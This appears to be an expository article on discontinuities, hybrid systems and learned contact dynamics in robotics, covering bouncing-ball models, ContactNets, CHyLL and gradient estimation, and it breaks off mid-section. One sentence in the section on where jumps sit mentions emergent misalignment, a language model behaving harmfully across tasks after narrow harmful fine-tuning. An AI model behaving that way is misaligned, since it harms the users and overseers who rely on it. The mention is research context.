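# Discontinuities and mode switches as sources of unexpected behavior in learned agents

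## What a discontinuity is, and where one can sit in a learned agent

A learned agent is a system that acquires its behavior from data or from trial and error, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Walking robots, trading programs and language models that carry out tasks can all be learned agents. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action or a distribution over actions. Training covers only a fraction of the situations the agent will later face, so the agent has to generalize, and most learning methods do this by treating similar situations alike. For example, a driving agent chooses nearly the same steering angle for two camera images that differ in a few pixels.

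That works in most of the world. But a robot's foot one millimetre above the floor has nothing to push against, while the same foot on the floor carries the robot's weight. A driver who crosses a border may have to change to the other side of the road. At these points, called discontinuities, a tiny difference in the situation makes a large difference to what happens next or to what the agent should do. Many discontinuities arise because a system switches from one mode of operation to another. An agent can perform badly at a discontinuity even if it performs well on both sides of it.

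### Continuity, Lipschitz constants and stiffness

A function is continuous at a point if keeping the change in input small enough keeps the change in output as small as one likes. At a discontinuity, even arbitrarily small changes in the input can change the output by more than some fixed amount. For example, postage may be one price for a letter of exactly 100 grams and the next price up for one that is even slightly heavier.

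Continuity by itself sets no limit on how fast a function may change. The Lipschitz constant does. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function allows, or, in symbols, the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| holds for every pair of inputs x and y. If L is 3, inputs that differ by 0.01 cannot give outputs that differ by more than 0.03. A discontinuous function has no Lipschitz constant, because the ratio grows without limit as two inputs close in on the jump from opposite sides. (Some continuous functions have none either: the square root is infinitely steep at zero.)

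A stiff response is very steep but still continuous. A stiff function can have a Lipschitz constant, but the constant is enormous. Contact between hard objects is the standard example. For *A Mass-Spring-Damper Model of a Bouncing Ball*, Nagurka and Huang (2004) dropped a 2.5-gram ping-pong ball from 30.5 cm onto a wooden laboratory bench and filmed the first bounce at high speed. The ball hit the bench at about 2.4 m/s and stayed in contact for 1.0 millisecond. Its coefficient of restitution (the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed) was about 0.93, so its velocity changed by about 4.7 m/s within that millisecond, an average acceleration nearly 500 times that of gravity. Purdue University's *1N-01 Impact Time*, a lecture demonstration in which a metal ball closes an electrical circuit when it touches a metal plate, also gives contact times of the order of milliseconds.

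Nagurka and Huang model the ball as a mass m on a spring with some damping. The spring's stiffness is roughly m(π/ΔT)², where ΔT is the contact time. Halving the contact time quadruples the stiffness, so the stiffness is hard to estimate accurately in practice. When they inferred the contact time from the sound of 70 bounces over 7.5 seconds, they got 3.4 milliseconds instead of 1.0, which gave a stiffness of 2.1 newtons per millimetre instead of 25.

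As the spring stiffens further, the contact time shrinks toward zero, and in the limit the velocity jumps. Whether an impact counts as stiff or discontinuous therefore depends partly on how often the velocity is measured. A sensor that reads the velocity every 5 milliseconds can record the ball moving down in one reading and up in the next.

### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system moves smoothly within each of several modes and switches between modes at discrete events. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, give a formal definition, whose main parts are these:

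- The modes are the discrete conditions of the system, each with its own rules of motion or behavior.
- The flow of a mode is the differential equation that the state obeys while the system stays in that mode.
- A guard is the set of states at which the system switches from one mode to another.
- A reset is the rule that gives the state just after a switch from the state just before it.

The hybrid automaton, an equivalent picture from computer science, is a graph whose nodes are the modes and whose arrows are the possible switches. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) illustrates it with a thermostat. The temperature x follows dx/dt = −0.1x when the heater is off and dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x when it is on. The heater may turn on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must turn on at 18. It may turn off above 21 and must turn off at 22.

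At 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it occurs because the threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back. At 20 degrees, the room cools by 2 degrees per unit of time when the heater is off and warms by 3 when it is on, so a learner needs both the temperature and the heater's mode to predict what comes next.

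Heemels, Lehmann and colleagues (2009), in *Introduction to hybrid systems*, point out that the temperature in this example never jumps, only its rate of change. They distinguish switches triggered by the state, as here, from switches triggered by a clock. They also warn designers that switching between two stable linear systems can produce an unstable whole, so checking each mode separately is not enough.

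Some mode switches involve no discontinuity. Kong and colleagues note that when a foot lifts off the ground, the forces do not change abruptly and the motion follows the same dynamics just before and just after. The discontinuity in a step occurs at touchdown.

### The bouncing ball

The simplest hybrid system with a real jump is a ball bouncing on a hard floor. Its state is its height and velocity. In flight, gravity reduces the velocity by 9.81 m/s every second. The guard is met when the height is zero and the ball is moving downward, and the reset reverses the velocity and multiplies it by the coefficient of restitution e. The number of modes is partly the modeler's choice. One is enough here, but *Path Integral Particle Filtering for Hybrid Systems via Saltation Matrices* (2026), which uses the ball as a test case, divides the flight into a rising mode and a falling mode, with a second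 guard at the top where the reset changes nothing.

A ball that falls from 1 m lands after 0.45 seconds at 4.43 m/s. With a coefficient of restitution of 0.8, it leaves the floor at 3.54 m/s upward, so its velocity jumps instantly by 7.97 m/s.

A second ball released at the same moment from 1 mm higher lands 0.23 milliseconds after the first. During that interval, one ball is rising at 3.5 m/s and the other is still falling at 4.4 m/s, so their velocities differ by about 8 m/s although their heights never differ by more than a millimetre. Starting the balls a tenth of a millimetre apart shortens the interval to 0.023 milliseconds, but the velocity gap within it is still about 8 m/s.

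Control theorists call this the peaking phenomenon. *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid trajectories* (Biemond, Heemels and colleagues, 2015) shows two bouncing trajectories whose impact times draw together and whose states between impacts agree more and more closely, yet the ordinary distance between them still spikes at every bounce. *Hybrid systems with state-triggered jumps* (Rijnen, Biemond and colleagues, 2020) concludes that comparing two such trajectories instant by instant is unsuitable. This matters for learning because the usual training error makes this comparison. A model that predicts the impact a quarter of a millisecond late is excellent for most purposes, but its velocity error is 8 m/s during that quarter of a millisecond.

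What happens after both balls have bounced is less dramatic. The saltation matrix, the subject of the tutorial by Kong and colleagues, says how a small gap between two trajectories changes across a switch. It has two ingredients: the reset acts on two slightly different states, and one trajectory spends slightly longer under the old mode's rules. For the ball, with impact speed v, it works out as follows:

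- new height gap = −e × old height gap
- new velocity gap = −e × old velocity gap + (1 + e)(g/v) × old height gap

With the numbers above, the 1 mm gap becomes −0.8 mm (the ball that started higher is now the lower one) and the velocities differ by 4 mm/s. So the two balls start close, differ greatly in velocity for 0.23 milliseconds, and are then close again. A calculation that differentiates only the reset leaves out the timing, so it gives the height gap the wrong sign, with the second ball still 1 mm above the first.

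The formula also shows a drawback of landing gently. Kong and colleagues describe a common strategy in robotics of slowing almost to zero before contact. Slowing the ball to 0.1 m/s shrinks its jump in velocity to 0.18 m/s, but it raises the factor (1 + e)(g/v) from 4 per second to 177 per second, so small differences in height turn into much larger differences in velocity. At a grazing contact, where the trajectory only just touches the guard, the formula no longer applies, and one of two neighboring trajectories may hit while the other misses.

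In this experiment, a stiff floor differs from a discontinuous one because the peak velocity gap between the balls shrinks as they start closer together, as continuity requires. If each ball stays in contact for 1 millisecond, like the ping-pong ball, the two contacts overlap, and the gap peaks at about 2.8 m/s for balls that start 1 mm apart and about 0.3 m/s for balls that start 0.1 mm apart. An agent with coarse data may be unable to tell the two floors apart. This is why *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) can call contact "nearly-discontinuous" and still treat it as a problem for learned models.

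Unlike the stiff ball, the ideal ball completes infinitely many bounces in a finite time, which is 4.1 seconds for a restitution of 0.8. Mathematicians call this Zeno behavior, and many theorems about hybrid systems assume it does not occur. A real ball stops bouncing once the remaining height is comparable to the amount its own weight compresses it.

Whether there is a jump can depend on how one describes the state. Biemond and colleagues propose a distance that treats the states just before and just after an impact as the same point. *CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method on a related idea. It glues each state on the guard to the state that the reset sends it to, so that the motion is continuous on the glued space. But to recover ordinary heights and velocities, the method has to map the glued space back, and that map can be discontinuous.

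### Chaos, bifurcation and phase transition

Writers on learned systems often use these words for any sudden change, but they mean different things.

Chaos is sensitivity to starting conditions that grows with time, and it can occur in a smooth system. Take the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by 4x(1 − x). Two starting values a millionth apart separate by a factor of about 2 per step on average, and after some 20 steps they are effectively unrelated. Yet each step has a Lipschitz constant of 4, so n steps together have one of at most 4 to the power n. Starting the two values close enough together therefore keeps them close at step 20, whereas no starting gap is small enough to guarantee this across a discontinuity. Chaos and discontinuity can also occur together. Heemels and colleagues describe an oscillator whose swings would grow forever without a reset that flips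 the sign of one variable. With the reset, its motion stays bounded and is chaotic.

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behavior as a parameter crosses a critical value. In the equation dx/dt = μx − x³, the state settles at 0 when μ is negative. Once μ is positive, 0 becomes unstable and the state settles at √μ or −√μ, depending on where it started. These two new resting states move away from 0 gradually, so the state doesn't jump. In other bifurcations, a resting state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, often with hysteresis when the parameter change is reversed.

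A phase transition is a rapid qualitative change in a system's behavior as one parameter varies slowly. Physicists use the term for systems of very many interacting parts. Iron, for example, loses its permanent magnetism above about 770 °C, although no single atom changes its nature. The net magnetization is the order parameter, a number that takes different characteristic values in different phases and so shows when a transition happens. Machine learning researchers use "phase transition" more loosely, for almost any sharp bend in a curve.

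### The smooth generalization argument

The reason for trusting a trained agent in situations it has not met can be set out as an argument.

1. Training covers nearby cases: every new situation lies close to one on which the agent did well.
2. Nearby cases have nearby right answers.
3. So the agent's errors on new situations stay small.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that the agent's own answers vary smoothly. This premise makes it possible to bound the error. Suppose the agent's error on the training cases is at most ε, every new case lies within a distance δ of a training case, the right answer has Lipschitz constant L, and the learned function has Lipschitz constant M. Then the error on a new case is at most ε + (L + M)δ. Denser data reduces δ, and the second term shrinks in proportion. If the agent feeds its own predictions back in, each step multiplies the accumulated error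 by at most M and adds a little more, so errors stay bounded when M is below 1 and may grow when M is above 1, as they do in chaotic systems.

A guard violates the second premise. Suppose the task is to predict a ball's velocity 0.4516 seconds after release, given the height from which it was dropped. By then, a ball dropped from 1.000 m has just bounced, while one dropped from 1.001 m is still falling. The correct velocities differ by 8 m/s even though the heights differ by only 1 mm. No L exists for this task, so the bound does not apply.

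Suppose a learner has perfect measurements of balls at heights from 0.9 m to 1.1 m, one for every millimetre, and predicts the velocity of each new ball by copying that of the nearest ball in its data. For nearly every height, its error is 2 mm/s or less. For a narrow range of heights between 1.000 m and 1.001 m, its error is 8 m/s, about four thousand times as much. Ten times as much data makes this range about ten times narrower and reduces the average error accordingly, but the error within the range remains 8 m/s.

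A learner restricted to continuous functions has a somewhat smaller worst-case error, but it is wrong over a wider range of heights. Any continuous function must be wrong by at least 4 m/s somewhere next to the jump, because it has to pass from one value to the other. If its Lipschitz constant is 100 m/s per metre of height, it takes 8 cm to do so, and in the middle it predicts a ball hanging almost motionless at the floor, which never happens.

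In many tasks the sliver is small enough to ignore, which explains why smooth methods work as often as they do. It matters more for an agent that regularly reaches the guard as part of its task. A walking robot puts a foot down at every step, and a grasping hand repeatedly makes and breaks contact. Kong and colleagues observe that most tools for planning, estimation, control and learning nevertheless assume continuous systems.

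### The places where a jump can sit

The ball's jump is in the physics, but the same definition applies to any function connected with an agent, as long as we specify its input and output.

| Place | Input | What jumps | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physics | State of the world | The next state, or its rate of change | A foot lands and its downward velocity drops to zero |
| The policy | Observation | The action | A car passes an obstacle on the left or on the right, never through the middle |
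| The map from reward or training to policy | Reward weights or training data | The policy that training produces | A slightly higher penalty for falling makes standing still score better than walking |
| The environment over time | Time | The rules of the environment | A market suspends trading, and old strategies stop working |
| The population of agents | Share of agents that behave in some way | What the rest of the population does | A few more users of a new convention bring everyone else over |
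| The measurement | Underlying ability or behavior | The reported score | A pass mark turns one extra point into a different result |

The fourth row, a lasting switch in the environment's rules, is a regime change, which the agent often cannot observe directly. The third row includes emergent misalignment, in which a language model behaves harmfully across many tasks after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow harmful one. For emergent misalignment, the question is whether the harmful behavior jumps as the training data change or only rises steeply.

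A jump can occur in one place without a jump in another. The thermostat follows a discontinuous policy, but the room's temperature changes continuously. A paddle under the bouncing ball can move smoothly while the ball's velocity jumps at every hit. A class whose knowledge improves steadily over a term can go from mostly failing to mostly passing within a week if most of the students are near the pass mark.

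## Learned models of contact and the bias toward smooth functions

A robot that plans ahead needs a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of the robot and the objects around it from the current state and the robot's command. Engineers can derive one from the laws of mechanics or train a neural network on recorded motion. Trained models often make errors at impacts, predicting that objects will sink into the floor, hover just above it, or keep drifting after they should have come to rest.

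### Why a network blurs a jump

A standard neural network alternates weighted sums with simple continuous functions such as tanh, so its output varies continuously with its input. Continuity alone forces an error next to a jump. Suppose the correct answer approaches a as the input x rises toward x₀, and a + J as x falls toward x₀. Suppose also that a continuous fit g stays within e of the correct answer on both sides. Following g toward x₀ from the left shows that g(x₀) lies within e of a. Following it from the right shows that g(x₀) also lies within e of a + J. Both can hold only if 2e ≥ J. So in any interval around the jump, however short, the worst error is at least J/2. (Strictly, the error comes as close to J/2 as one likes and may not quite reach it.)

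Limiting the steepness of g also sets a minimum width for the region where its error is large. Suppose the correct answer is exactly a to the left of the jump and a + J to the right, and g has Lipschitz constant L. Wherever the error is at most J/4, g is at most a + J/4 on the left and at least a + 3J/4 on the right. Between the last such point on the left and the first on the right, g must climb by at least J/2, which takes a distance of at least J/(2L). The error exceeds J/4 throughout that interval.

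The bouncing ball's velocity at a fixed moment jumps by about 8 m/s as the drop height varies. A fit whose slope is at most L = 400 m/s per metre errs by more than 2 m/s over at least 1 cm of drop heights. A fit ten times as steep can shrink that range to 1 mm, but its worst error is still 4 m/s. If the fit crosses a jump of size J in a straight ramp, its squared error, integrated over all heights, is J³/(12L), so doubling L halves it. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be badly wrong at the moment of contact.

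Large weights can make a network very steep, so the bound only partly explains the blur. Training explains much of the rest. Parmar and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, tends to find the smoothest function that fits the data. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to strengthen this tendency.

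Measurement noise has a similar effect. Suppose a sensor cannot distinguish a drop from 1.000 m from one of 1.001 m, and half of the balls in the data are rising at 3.5 m/s while the other half are still falling at 4.4 m/s. Always predicting one of these outcomes gives a mean squared error of about 32, while predicting their average, 0.4 m/s downward, gives about 16. Training on squared error therefore leads even a perfectly flexible learner to predict a velocity that is wrong for every ball.

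### The falling mass and the die

In 2021, Parmar and colleagues measured how much contact harms learning by varying the stiffness of simulated ground. They express stiffness as the upward acceleration the ground gives an object per metre of penetration, so ground with a stiffness of 2,500 accelerates an object that has sunk in 1 cm at 25 m/s².

Their simplest test used a point mass that starts 1 m above springy ground, with an initial velocity between 3 m/s downward and 5 m/s upward. They trained networks to predict its velocity one second later, using 100 networks for each of two ground stiffnesses, 100 and 2,500. Each network had its own 20 noisy training examples, plus 20 more for deciding when to stop training. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each stiffness. On the stiffer ground, the training loss was 197% higher than on the softer ground, the error against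 the true curve was 413% higher, and the variance between models was 309% higher.

The physics helps explain the size of the effect. A mass launched upward at about 3.9 m/s hits the ground after exactly one second, moving at 5.9 m/s. The stiffer ground stops it in about 0.02 seconds and the softer ground in about 0.12. The mass is therefore still stopping at the one-second mark only for launch velocities within a range of about 0.12 m/s on the stiffer ground and 0.7 m/s on the softer. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Twenty examples spread over 8 m/s are 0.4 m/s apart on average, so the network's training data may include no example of the stop on the stiffer ground.

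The main experiment simulated a 10 cm, 0.37 kg cube tumbling onto flat ground in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robot learning. The training data consisted of 10,000 throws for each of three stiffnesses, with added noise of about a millimetre and a degree. The networks were again tuned separately for each setting. The best design in all three was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of past states (here 16) and carries a memory from one to the next. The hard setting worked best with no weight decay and the other two with a little, which is consistent with smoothing penalties such as weight decay doing harm at impacts.

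Some of the error on hard ground is unavoidable, because a small mistake in the starting position changes which corner hits first. To separate this from failures of learning, Parmar and colleagues split the test error into three parts:

test error = oracle error + (training error − oracle error) + (test error − training error)

The oracle is the simulator that generated the data, started from the same noisy measurements as the network, so its error comes only from the noise. This is the first part of the network's error. The second part is the network's failure to fit its training data, and the third is its failure to generalize.

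| Ground | Stiffness | Average deepest penetration | Oracle error, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.0836 |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 0.0110 |
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 0.0032 |

The oracle error rose steeply with stiffness, but on hard ground it accounted for only about half of the training error. With plentiful data, the rest of the training error was nearly ten times as large on hard ground as on soft ground. Increasing the data from 50 to 5,000 throws cut the generalization error more than a hundredfold on medium and soft ground, but less than tenfold on hard ground.

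The gap was largest when the networks predicted 50 steps ahead, about a third of a second, by feeding their own predictions back in. Hard-contact models trained on 5,000 throws did worse than soft-contact models trained on 50. Sensitivity to noise cannot explain this. The oracle's average position error was 4.3% of the cube's width on hard ground and 2.9% on soft ground, and the learned models' errors were at least ten times as large.

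Recurrent networks also lost their advantage on hard ground, where they predicted one step ahead better than simpler networks but did worse over many steps. Parmar and colleagues suspect that a recurrent network can predict a smooth trajectory well enough by extrapolating from recent velocities, and that this fails when the velocity changes almost instantly.

Their results also cast doubt on simulated benchmarks. The hard setting is close to MuJoCo's default, yet it lets the cube sink into the ground by more than a tenth of its width. Popular benchmark suites often keep the default values instead of tuning them for realism. A learning method that does well on such a benchmark may never have been tested on impacts as abrupt as those on a real robot.

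### The objection that real contact is only stiff

Real objects deform when they collide, so their velocities change continuously. The J/2 bound applies only to discontinuous jumps, and a steep enough network could in principle match a stiff response exactly. The difficulty might therefore seem to be an artifact of idealized physics.

The data from Parmar and colleagues are a good answer to this because their simulated ground is compliant. The damage appeared at a stiffness that lets a cube sink 12 mm, far softer than most real contact. In the units used here, the ping-pong ball that Nagurka and Huang dropped on a bench had a stiffness of about 10 million, 4,000 times the hard setting.

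The bound weakens gradually if the correct answer climbs by J over a width w instead of jumping. A fit with Lipschitz constant L must then err by at least (J − Lw)/2 at one end of the climb or the other. With J = 8, L = 400 and a climb one millimetre wide, that is 3.8 m/s, compared with 4 m/s for a true jump. The size of the error depends on how the width of the climb compares with the spacing of the data, the noise and the steepness that training allows.

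The same formula suggests that the harm levels off once the climb is much narrower than the gaps between training examples. The experiments cover only three stiffnesses and one passive object, so they cannot show whether this happens.

### ContactNets

One remedy is to have the network learn something that stays smooth through an impact. When a cube lands, its velocity changes abruptly, but the height of each corner above the floor does not. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) trains a model to predict such heights as signed distances, which are positive when two surfaces are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. The jump in velocity then follows from the mechanical rule that surfaces push on each other only when they touch, and hard enough to prevent overlap.

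The method works as follows:

1. From the known masses and gravity, compute the velocity the object would have had without contact. The difference from the measured velocity gives the total contact impulse (force multiplied by time).
2. Use the model to compute the signed distance at each possible contact point. The gradient of this distance gives the direction in which the floor can push.
3. Search for the set of impulses that best explains the measured total, with penalties for pushing across a gap, for leaving surfaces overlapping and for friction that does not oppose sliding.
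4. Adjust the model to reduce whatever penalty remains after the search.
5. To make predictions, pass the learned distances to a standard contact solver, which computes the impulses and produces the jump in velocity.

The third and fourth steps avoid differentiating through the jump. For example, suppose a mass falls onto a floor of unknown height and stops without bouncing. Let F be the measured impulse and d the distance between the guessed floor and the mass's final position. The search minimizes d²λ² + (F − λ)² over the impulse λ. The minimum is at λ = F/(1 + d²), where the penalty is F²d²/(1 + d²). This penalty falls smoothly to zero as the guessed height approaches the true height. Ordinary prediction error would jump during the same search, because a tiny change in the guessed height can turn a predicted landing into a predicted fall.

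Pfrommer and colleagues tested ContactNets on 570 tosses of a real 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden surface. They compared it with a network that predicts the contact impulse directly and was given the same information about gravity and mass. With 32 training tosses, ContactNets matched the position accuracy of the best competing network trained on 256 tosses and predicted rotation more accurately. In the competing network's predictions, the cube sank into the floor by more than 20% of its width on average, and more data barely helped. The average was just under 2% for the simpler version of ContactNets, which learns only the cube's corners and the orientation of the floor.

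These results depend on the strong assumptions that the motion without contact is known exactly, the objects are rigid, and they do not bounce on impact. The researchers covered the cube's corners with a soft, low-friction material to make contact more regular, and they started the learned geometry from a noisy version of the correct one. A version that replaced the corners with a general neural network was hard to train, partly because the network could begin with a "ceiling" above the cube instead of a floor below it.

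Residual physics keeps an imperfect simulator and trains a network to correct its mistakes. Parmar and colleagues note that if the simulator puts the jump in the wrong place, the network has to learn two jumps where the original problem had one. For example, if the simulated floor is a millimetre too high, the simulated ball bounces 0.23 milliseconds early, and the network's correction has to go from zero to about −8 m/s and back within that time.

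### Neural event functions

ContactNets relies on a good deal of built-in mechanics. A more general approach structures the model as a hybrid system and learns each part. It starts from the neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a network outputs the rate of change of the state and a numerical solver adds up the changes over time. By itself, a neural ODE can only produce trajectories that are continuous in time, so it cannot make a bouncing ball reverse velocity instantly.

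*Learning Neural Event Functions for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Amos and Nickel, 2020) adds an event function, which reaches zero at the guard, and an update function, which acts as the reset. The solver follows the smooth motion until the event function reaches zero, applies the update, and continues from the new state. Networks can learn the smooth dynamics, the event function and the update function, and nobody has to specify in advance when events happen or how many there are.

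Training requires a formula for how much a small change in the state shifts the time of an event. To first order, the shift is the change in the event function divided by the rate at which that function is approaching zero. For the ball, the event function is the height, and the formula gives a delay of 0.23 milliseconds for a ball 1 mm higher. Like the saltation matrix, the formula fails at a grazing contact, where the rate approaches zero and the estimated shift grows without limit.

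The event model was more accurate than a plain neural ODE in only one of two tests. On a simulated particle that circles a track and changes its law of motion at certain boundaries, the event model had a mean squared error of 0.093, against 0.157 for the plain neural ODE and 0.261 for a recurrent network. On two balls colliding in a box, its error after 100 steps was 0.19, no better than the plain neural ODE's 0.18. However, the plain model needed about 7,800 network evaluations per prediction, because it approximated each collision with a very stiff response, while the event model needed about 700, counting both the motion and the event function.

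Models with similar average errors failed in different ways. Chen and colleagues found that the plain neural ODE and the recurrent network sometimes replaced a series of short bounces with a ball hovering in mid-air, which keeps the squared error low. The event model predicted bounces but could not always recover from an early mistake, and its longer predictions sometimes became chaotic. For a robot that has to catch the ball, predicting a bounce at slightly the wrong time is probably more useful than predicting that the ball will hover.

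The approach also depends on events occurring during training in a way the model can learn from. Teng and colleagues observe that it fails if the initial event function never triggers an event, and that a badly placed guard can trigger endless events and stall the solver. In their comparison, the event model failed on all four systems, including a bouncing ball. They used multilayer networks for the guard and the reset, whereas Chen and colleagues successfully fitted their own bouncing ball with linear functions for the motion and the event. The failures are therefore better evidence that the method is hard to train than that it is limited in what it can represent.

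### CHyLL

CHyLL, published by Teng and colleagues in December 2025, makes the motion continuous without an event function by gluing each state on the guard to the state that follows the reset. The glued space generally needs more dimensions than the original. For example, suppose a particle moves steadily across a square and reappears at the opposite edge whenever it reaches a side. Joining the opposite edges turns the square into a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which the particle never jumps, but a torus needs three dimensions. Twisting one pair of edges before joining them gives a Klein bottle, which needs four to avoid passing through itself. A theorem by Hassler Whitney guarantees that 2n dimensions are enough for any smooth n-dimensional surface.

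CHyLL learns the gluing from recorded trajectories alone. An encoder network maps each state into the larger space, and a neural ODE learns the motion there. The method flags consecutive measurements that are unusually far apart for the time between them, treats them as the two sides of a reset, and trains the encoder to place them close together. The encoder could satisfy this by mapping every state to a single point, so one penalty keeps the points spread out. Another preserves angles to limit how much the encoder distorts the space. A separate decoder, trained afterwards, turns points in the larger space back into ordinary states.

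The decoder still has to reproduce the jump, and because it is an ordinary continuous network, the J/2 bound applies to it. But the simulation runs entirely in the larger space, so the decoder's blur never enters the next prediction. Teng and colleagues can also refine the decoder's output by searching for the state whose encoding lies closest to the predicted point. The result can jump, and in the bouncing-ball example the search removed the velocity errors at impact.

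They trained CHyLL on 800 simulated trajectories of each of three simple systems and tested it on 200 more. They also tried it on a model of a three-link walking robot. The mean squared errors over long predictions were as follows:

| System | CHyLL, decoder only | CHyLL, with search | Neural ODE | Neural ODE with recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.271 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.710 |
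| Torus | 0.0165 | 0.0164 | 0.0830 | 0.0817 |
| Klein bottle | 0.0237 | 0.0220 | 0.0627 | 0.0678 |
| Three-link walker | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.275 | 0.253 |

CHyLL's clearest success is on the torus, where its error was about a fifth of its rivals'. On the bouncing ball, CHyLL with its decoder did 18% better than the neural ODE, but the standard deviation of its error across training runs was 0.07, slightly more than the difference between the two models. The neural ODE's balls also sank well into the ground, while CHyLL's did not. CHyLL's lead on the walker is too small to mean much.

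The angle-preserving penalty mattered more than gluing. Removing the gluing term raised the ball's error from 0.271 to 0.371 and nearly tripled the torus's, while removing the angle-preserving penalty raised the ball's error to 1.99. The penalty against collapse helped only on the Klein bottle and made the ball and torus results worse. All three simple systems had lower errors with eight dimensions than with the usual four, and higher errors with three.

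The models ranked differently in a control test, where a planner used each one to move a simulated paddle so that a ball kept bouncing to a height of 1.2 m. A Koopman model, which represents the motion as linear in a high-dimensional space, had the lowest average cost over ten trials, 4.4, compared with 5.2 for CHyLL and 259 for the neural ODE. Yet in the long prediction test, a Koopman model had by far the worst error on the bouncing ball, 4,488. The planner looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, so poor accuracy over longer periods probably mattered little.

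The theory behind CHyLL assumes that every reset is reversible, meaning that two different states before an impact never lead to the same state after it. A ball that rebounds meets this condition, but an object that stops dead does not, because every impact speed ends at zero. ContactNets was built for dead stops, so neither method's assumptions cover both kinds of impact. CHyLL also assumes deterministic motion and a fully measured state. When an agent controls the system, a sudden command can look like a reset.

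### Learned simulators since 2023

Some researchers doubt that networks need special machinery for contact. Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, tested general-purpose graph networks, which represent a scene as connected points and compute how each point affects its neighbors. With no assumptions specific to contact, these networks predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered simulators, even after training on only 8 to 16 tosses. This is strong evidence that the results of Parmar and colleagues do not reflect a limit on neural networks in general. It is consistent with the J/2 bound, because a network can predict almost every throw accurately and still blur a thin region around each impact. Many graph networks also connect only points within a cut-off distance, so their output can jump when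 a new connection appears.

Simulators from 2026 combine a well-chosen architecture with some built-in physics. *PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computes the motion under gravity and the robot's commands analytically, and uses a trained graph network only to correct that motion for contacts and joint limits. The analytical part contains no contacts, so the network never has to cancel a misplaced jump. The network corrects the positions of points on each surface. These positions do not jump at an impact, and the simulator derives velocities from successive positions.

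Their ablations, which removed or replaced one component at a time, allow a rough comparison of physics with architecture. In simulated scenes with only robots, the full model's average position error over the first 1.2 seconds was 15 cm. The error rose to 34 cm without the analytical motion, to 60 cm when a transformer that processes the whole scene at once replaced the graph network, and to 66 cm without the layers that treat rotated scenes alike. Separating free motion from contact helped, but the architecture mattered more, which fits the findings of Allen and colleagues.

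Son and colleagues also trained a walking policy in PaletteSim and ran it on a real humanoid robot. Its average position error was 26% lower than that of a policy trained in a fast version of MuJoCo. After calibration on 400 of the real cube tosses from the ContactNets project, PaletteSim predicted 85 other tosses more accurately than two conventional physics engines did.

Related projects also keep contact explicit. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports lower prediction errors in robot manipulation when the model receives an explicit representation of contact. Neural Robot Dynamics, an earlier system, uses conventional geometry to detect collisions and learns the robot's response, but it accepts contact only at predefined points. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. In simulation, a robot climbed all six test platforms when it planned with the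 new model, but only one when it planned with the fixed-contact version.

Average trajectory error can still hide poor contact in these newer systems. *RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its network an estimated signed distance between nearby surfaces, much as ContactNets does, and also measures how far objects overlap. Removing the sign from the distance raised the trajectory error moderately, but raised the excess penetration from 2.2 mm to 7.9 mm. Doubling the number of surface points from 512 to 1,024 reduced the position error only from 112 mm to 111 mm, but reduced the excess penetration from 6.2 mm to 2.2 mm.

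Ouyang and colleagues also tested the model on real billiard balls after training it only in simulation. After 100 frames, its position error was 272 mm, compared with 183 mm for a conventional physics engine. They attribute much of the error to inaccurate camera measurements of where the balls started.

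## How discontinuities mislead gradient-based training

Training usually improves a policy by changing its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, in small steps that lower an expected loss, such as the average distance by which a robot misses its target. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, the slope of the expected loss with respect to each parameter, which the training program has to estimate from a limited number of simulated trials. Near a discontinuity, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the simulator is perfect, and the trials may agree so closely that they show no sign of the error.

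Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues analyzed this problem and proposed a remedy in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated their experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) and concluded that ordinary random scatter matters more than this problem on standard robot tasks.

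### First-order and zeroth-order estimates

In the simplest case, the policy outputs a single number θ, random noise w shifts it to θ + w, and the trial costs c(θ + w). The expected cost F(θ) is the average over the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a batch of trials gives two different estimates of the slope of F:

- The first-order estimate differentiates the simulator in each trial and averages the results. It is the mean of c′(θ + w).
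- The zeroth-order estimate uses only the costs. It is the mean of (c(θ + w) − b)·w/σ², where the baseline b is a constant that can reduce scatter without changing the expected result.

The zeroth-order estimate is positive if trials with positive noise tend to have a higher loss than trials with negative noise. It uses only the simulator's outputs, not its derivatives. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training legged robots, works this way. The first-order estimate needs a differentiable simulator, which returns derivatives along with the motion.

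Derivatives are usually useful on smooth problems. Onoda and colleagues give an example where the outcome is the sum of d inputs, so every slope is exactly 1. A single derivative gives the right answer, while one zeroth-order sample of each slope has variance d + 1. With 100 inputs, reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 10,000 trials.

### What noise does to the objective

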